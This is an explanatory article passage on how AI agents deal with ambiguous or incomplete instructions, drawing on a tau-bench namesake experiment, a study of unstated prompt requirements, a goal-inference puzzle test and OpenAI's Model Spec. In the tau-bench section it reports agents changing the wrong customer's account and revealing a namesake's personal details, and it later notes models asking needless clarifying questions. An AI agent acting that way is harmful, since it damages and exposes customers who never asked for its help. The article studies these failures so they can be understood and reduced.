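To test longer conversations, Zhao and colleagues used tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an online shop. Its search looks up customers by name and postcode and returns the first match. No two customers in the original data share both, so for each of 87 tasks the researchers added a second customer with the same name and postcode. Thirteen earlier agents handled a total of 1,131 conversations under each condition. In the version described below, the simulated customer knew her street address and gave it if asked.

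| Search | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the namesake's data | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No namesake | – | – | 66.0% |
| First match only, namesake stored first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| First match only, real customer stored first | 0% | 0% | 65.0% |
| All matches | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
| All matches, with house numbers partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

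The second and third rows differ only in the order of the records, which neither the customer nor the agent knows. With the benchmark's original customers, the newest models also changed the wrong account, Opus 5.5 in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40.

Listing all the matches prevents most of these errors but creates a privacy problem, because agents read both profiles to tell the customers apart. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) recommends specific questions, such as whether the user means Alex Chen from the launch team or Alex Kumar from customer success. Such questions work well among colleagues, but in a shop they reveal one customer's details to another. Even when the search hid part of the house number, agents mentioned the namesake's street in nearly two thirds of the conversations where this could happen.

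The redesigned search avoids this by returning no candidates when several customers match. It reports that there are two and requires a street address, then returns an account only if the street matches. If the customer tells the truth, the two zeros follow from the design. The experiment also shows that agents still finished about as many tasks as when there was no namesake.

However, the customer has to know something that distinguishes the accounts. In 59 of the 87 original tasks, the customer had only a name and a postcode. When the search listed both accounts, the newest models never changed the wrong one, but they completed only 11 of 80 tasks, mostly because they asked for an email address the customer didn't have. The street check also doesn't prove identity, since anyone who knows the address can pass it. The researchers didn't compare it with simply telling agents to ask for the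 street.

The wrong-account rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in real shops, because the researchers created every namesake. They also surveyed 418 search tools and found only four that clearly return just the first of several possible matches. A more common fault is cutting off a longer list without any notice. Among the tools from outside benchmarks that limit their results, 85 (40%) gave no sign that more might exist. In 73 of those, the underlying service had supplied such a sign and the tool dropped it. Most of these tools return at least ten records, so they would show both of Sophia Silva's reservations, but an agent shown only the first ten matches would have no reason to think there was an eleventh.

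## A travel assistant whose prompt never mentions visas

A complete search could reveal that the airline customer had forgotten a second reservation, but an assistant can't find out by searching what its developer forgot to ask for. Developers build products on language models by writing a *prompt*, a standing text that tells the model how to treat every customer, and whatever they didn't think of is missing from it.

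Suppose a travel assistant's prompt tells it to specialise in destinations, accommodation, activities, dining and culture. The prompt also tells it to be friendly, to ask about the traveller's interests and not to handle bookings. A traveller then asks for a seven-day trip to China in July. Neither the prompt nor the request mentions visas. Both come from *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), with the prompt slightly shortened here.

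An assistant that took the five topics as a complete list would leave visas out. One that thought the developer didn't care would mention them only if they fit. Either way, a traveller who needs a visa may not find out until the airport. The developer would almost certainly have wanted travellers reminded, so her silence is uninformative.

Yang and colleagues accept that developers sometimes leave a behaviour open because they don't care about it, but think it at least as likely that the developers haven't noticed the gap. Treating the silence as indifference also overlooks that even a developer who doesn't mind what the assistant does may want it to do the same thing every time, so that customers know what to expect.

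### Sixty requirements, each stated in half the prompts

To find out what models do about such gaps, Yang and colleagues collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, describing products and explaining code. They took some from existing prompts and used GPT-4o to generate others, based either on what could go wrong or on models' actual answers. Three people then marked the requirements they thought were important.

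Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task, rotated so that every requirement appeared in half the prompts. Programs checked the answers against all 20 and agreed with a human reviewer 95.6% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 met it by 22.6% on average, and by up to 93.1%. Yet in 41.1% of cases, the model met the unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers. Yang and colleagues call this guessing the requirement, and how often it happened depended on the kind of requirement:

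| Requirement left out of the prompt | Cases in which the model guessed it |
|---|---|
| Any | 41.1% |
| About format | 70.7% |
| About content | 39.9% |
| About style | 32.0% |
| Applies to every request | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Taken from an existing prompt | 65.2% |
| Found by examining models' answers | 21.5% |

A visa reminder applies only to some trips abroad, which makes it a conditional requirement, one of the kinds that models guessed least often. Even the 22.9% figure is probably too high, because the checking programs were instructed to count a requirement as met whenever it did not apply. If only one traveller in fifty needed a visa, an assistant that never mentioned visas would score 98% and count as having guessed the requirement.

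Judging by the figure for existing prompts, developers often ask for things the model would have done anyway. One reason may be that companies train models to do what developers commonly ask for. Developers also seldom wrote conditional requirements. About three of the 21 requirements from existing prompts were conditional, compared with 21 of the other 39.

Grice's account would lead a hearer to expect nearly the reverse. A cooperative speaker mentions what the hearer might otherwise miss and leaves out what the hearer would do unprompted, as the woman in the kitchen left out scraping the plates. A model that reasons "she would have mentioned visas if they mattered" wrongly assumes that developers write prompts this way.

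### Why the developer doesn't notice

Developers usually improve a prompt by reading some answers and adding an instruction when they see something wrong. A missing reminder is easy to overlook this way. Yang and colleagues calculate how many answers a developer has to read to have probability $s$ of catching the gap:

$$N = \frac{\log(1-s)}{\log(1 - r\,v\,n)}$$

Here $r$ is the probability that the requirement applies to a given request, $v$ the probability that the model then violates it, and $n$ the probability that the developer notices. The formula multiplies the three, much as McGrew's test for arguments from silence does. If a requirement applies to 20% of requests, the model violates it in half of those, and the developer always notices, then she must read 29 answers to have a 95% chance of finding the requirement.

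Missing visa reminders are probably harder to catch. Suppose a reminder is needed in 10% of conversations, the assistant forgets half of them, and the developer notices half of those omissions, since nothing on the page looks wrong. She would have to read 119 answers to have a 95% chance of noticing at least one omission, and she may have to repeat the work whenever the model changes.

A developer can't control whether a model update preserves behavior she never asked for. Yang and colleagues compared three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Between versions, performance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One minor update made GPT-4o 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim. A travel assistant that has always mentioned visas could likewise stop after an update, even if nobody changed the prompt.

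### Stating everything

A longer prompt could cover the omission, but models followed requirements less reliably when a prompt contained many of them. They met a single requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. With 19 requirements, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3.

In about 11% of pairs of requirements, stating one made the model more than 5% worse at meeting the other. For example, asking for an explanation that beginners can follow conflicted with asking for a description of how the code handles errors. Performance also fell on some requirements that had no obvious conflict. Llama 3.3 became 63.9% less likely to mention whether transport was available, apparently because the prompt contained so many other instructions.

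Yang and colleagues therefore wrote a program that searches for the best set of requirements to state, leaving out those the model meets anyway. Compared with prompts that stated 19 requirements, its prompts were more than 40% shorter and raised the average score by 3.8%. For travel advice, though, the score rose only from 80.3% to 81.0%. The program can choose only among requirements that somebody has written down, so it can't help a developer who has never thought of visas.

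These models are old by late 2026 standards. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern on two further tasks, but it dates from 2025. Today's models probably guess more of the unstated requirements and are less likely to lose track. Even within the study, o3-mini guessed about a fifth more of them than Llama 3.3. Long prompts still seem to have drawbacks, since OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their prompts and instruction files to avoid "bloated context". In July 2026, *Coding Agents Are Guessing* found that newer agents can still fill gaps badly.

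The result about updates seems the least likely to be out of date, because it requires only that two versions of a model tend to behave differently, however capable both are.

### Which gem does she want?

A model that can't learn anything from the developer's silence can still learn from the traveller's purpose. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) tested how well models recover a purpose from an incomplete instruction. They used the same kind of puzzle as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, with coloured keys, locked doors and gems. A simulated person takes a few steps and then asks for help. The agent has to work out which gem she wants and plan how to get it for her.

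In one case, she walks towards a gem behind a blue door and a red door and says, "Can you pass me the blue key?" An agent that brings only the blue key leaves her stuck at the red door.

Saad and colleagues wrote 20 such scenarios, of which eight had clear instructions, six had ambiguous ones and six had incomplete ones. They define an incomplete instruction as one that breaches Grice's maxim of quantity by giving less information than the hearer needs. Whether these instructions breach the maxim is debatable. If the person's route shows which gem she wants, her partner can work out the second key, and on Grice's account she may have said as much as was required. A breach in the stricter sense would be an omission that the hearer can't repair from the context.

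The agents ran on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma-3-27B. In one version, the model got two worked scenarios, as did the 52 students who took the same test. In the other, it got seven examples with the reasoning spelled out, plus some extra rules.

| | Goal identified, two examples | Goal identified, seven examples and extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
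| Gemma-3-27B | 1 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Students | 80% | – |

Saad and colleagues conclude that the better versions of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. But the comparison favours the models, because the students had only two examples. With the same help, GPT-4o identified half of the goals. The scores also include the eight clear instructions, so they don't show how well anyone did on the incomplete ones alone.

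One of the extra rules told the model to infer which gem the person wanted and make sure they got it, even if the instruction was unclear, so the model no longer had to decide whether to look beyond the words. The developer of a travel assistant might get a similar benefit from a line such as "make sure the traveller can actually take this trip", which covers visas, vaccinations and closed mountain passes even if she hasn't thought of them.

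The students made mistakes too. In the hardest scenario, the person asks for "the red key" while walking towards a blue one. There are two red keys, one within reach and one behind a blue door. Only 56% of the students identified her goal, and some chose the key behind the door.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

The companies that make the models also give them written guidance on unstated wishes. OpenAI publishes its guidance as the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. It revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment for "situations their instructions don't explicitly address".

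The new Spec warns against two opposite errors, in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that takes instructions only literally fails in exactly the cases its users did not foresee. But a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces their judgment with its own. Under the Spec, the model should consider how the user would respond to overlooked consequences and raise them where appropriate, without treating its prediction of the user's decision as one the user has made.

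Under this guidance, the travel assistant should plan the trip to China and mention the visa. It shouldn't decide that the traveller would hate the paperwork and send her to a visa-free country instead.

Mowshowitz reports that if a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possibilities where it can, and otherwise ask or offer a safer alternative. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about hard cases.

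Sometimes a user's unstated wish is for the agent to leave something out. In *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, Loupia (2026) describes a user who asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing the restaurant. She has told ChatGPT in another conversation that she is pregnant. She hasn't asked it to keep this from her colleagues, but it should leave the pregnancy out of the message.

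The Spec sets defaults for matters on which nobody has expressed a preference. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the October revision, calls them the model's "best guess". A model may adjust weak defaults, such as tone, to hints in the conversation. Only an explicit instruction can override stronger ones, such as truthfulness, so a prompt that doesn't mention honesty does not permit the model to mislead. The October version keeps this distinction. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a user can ask for a one-sided view, but the model should not infer that wish from what it thinks the user would like to hear. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

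Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts it with OpenAI's document, which consists of principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic's emphasises character and virtue. Rules can have gaps, just as the developer's prompt does. Good character might fill those gaps, but a developer will find it harder to predict how. OpenAI defends detailed rules on similar grounds, arguing that they let people anticipate what a model will do without writing an instruction for every case.

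### When a question is worth the interruption

The assistant could also ask. Let $g$ be the probability that its best guess is right, $L$ the loss if the guess is wrong, and $c$ the cost of the question to the person who has to answer it. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

$$(1-g)\,L > c$$

Suppose answering a question takes the traveller half a minute. If the assistant wrongly guesses that she wants a chatty tone, she loses perhaps a minute asking for a plainer version, so a question about tone is worth asking only if the guess would be wrong more than half the time. Missing the trip for lack of a visa might be as bad for her as losing 1,000 minutes. A question about visas is therefore worth asking if there is more than one chance in 2,000 that she needs a visa and doesn't know it.

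The loss depends partly on whether the traveller can see the mistake in time. Yang and colleagues think unstated requirements matter less to people who write a prompt for themselves, since they can read the answer and try again. The traveller can spot a wrong tone but not a missing warning. For agents, the loss also depends on whether the action can be undone, as with the cancelled flight. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files. OpenAI tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask where appropriate.

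Often the assistant can both guess and ask. It can give the traveller her plan, add that she may need a visa depending on her passport, and offer to check if she says which passport she holds. She can read this in a few seconds and ignore the offer if she already has a visa. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a weak default from an earlier version of the Spec that combined the two approaches, telling the assistant to state its assumptions, and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate.

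It is better for the assistant to ask a question when no single plan would suit every likely answer. A plan for someone who can walk ten miles a day is of little use to someone in a wheelchair, and writing both plans would waste more of the traveller's time than asking. If every likely answer would lead to the same plan, asking only wastes the traveller's time.

Models don't yet distinguish these cases reliably. Given two examples, GPT-4o labelled all 20 instructions in the key puzzles as unclear, including the eight clear ones. Given seven examples, it still mislabelled five of the eight. If it had asked about every instruction it labelled unclear, many of its questions would have been needless. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much newer model, did ask needless questions in the office tasks described earlier.

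Asking also doesn't help if neither the assistant nor the traveller has thought of visas. The assistant won't ask about them, and the traveller won't mention them when asked, "Is there anything else I should know?" An assistant that does think of visas can ask her about her passport and plans, but it can't ask the developer, who knows what the product is for, because the developer is not in the conversation.

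The best time to ask the developer is before the assistant has any customers. A model could review her draft prompt and generate questions, such as whether the assistant should warn people about entry rules, bad weather or dangerous activities. If this takes her five minutes and 1,000 travellers later use the assistant, it works out to 0.3 seconds per traveller. Yang and colleagues similarly recommend that developers look for missing requirements systematically, keep a list of the important ones, and test all of them after every change of model, including the ones they decided to leave out of the prompt.
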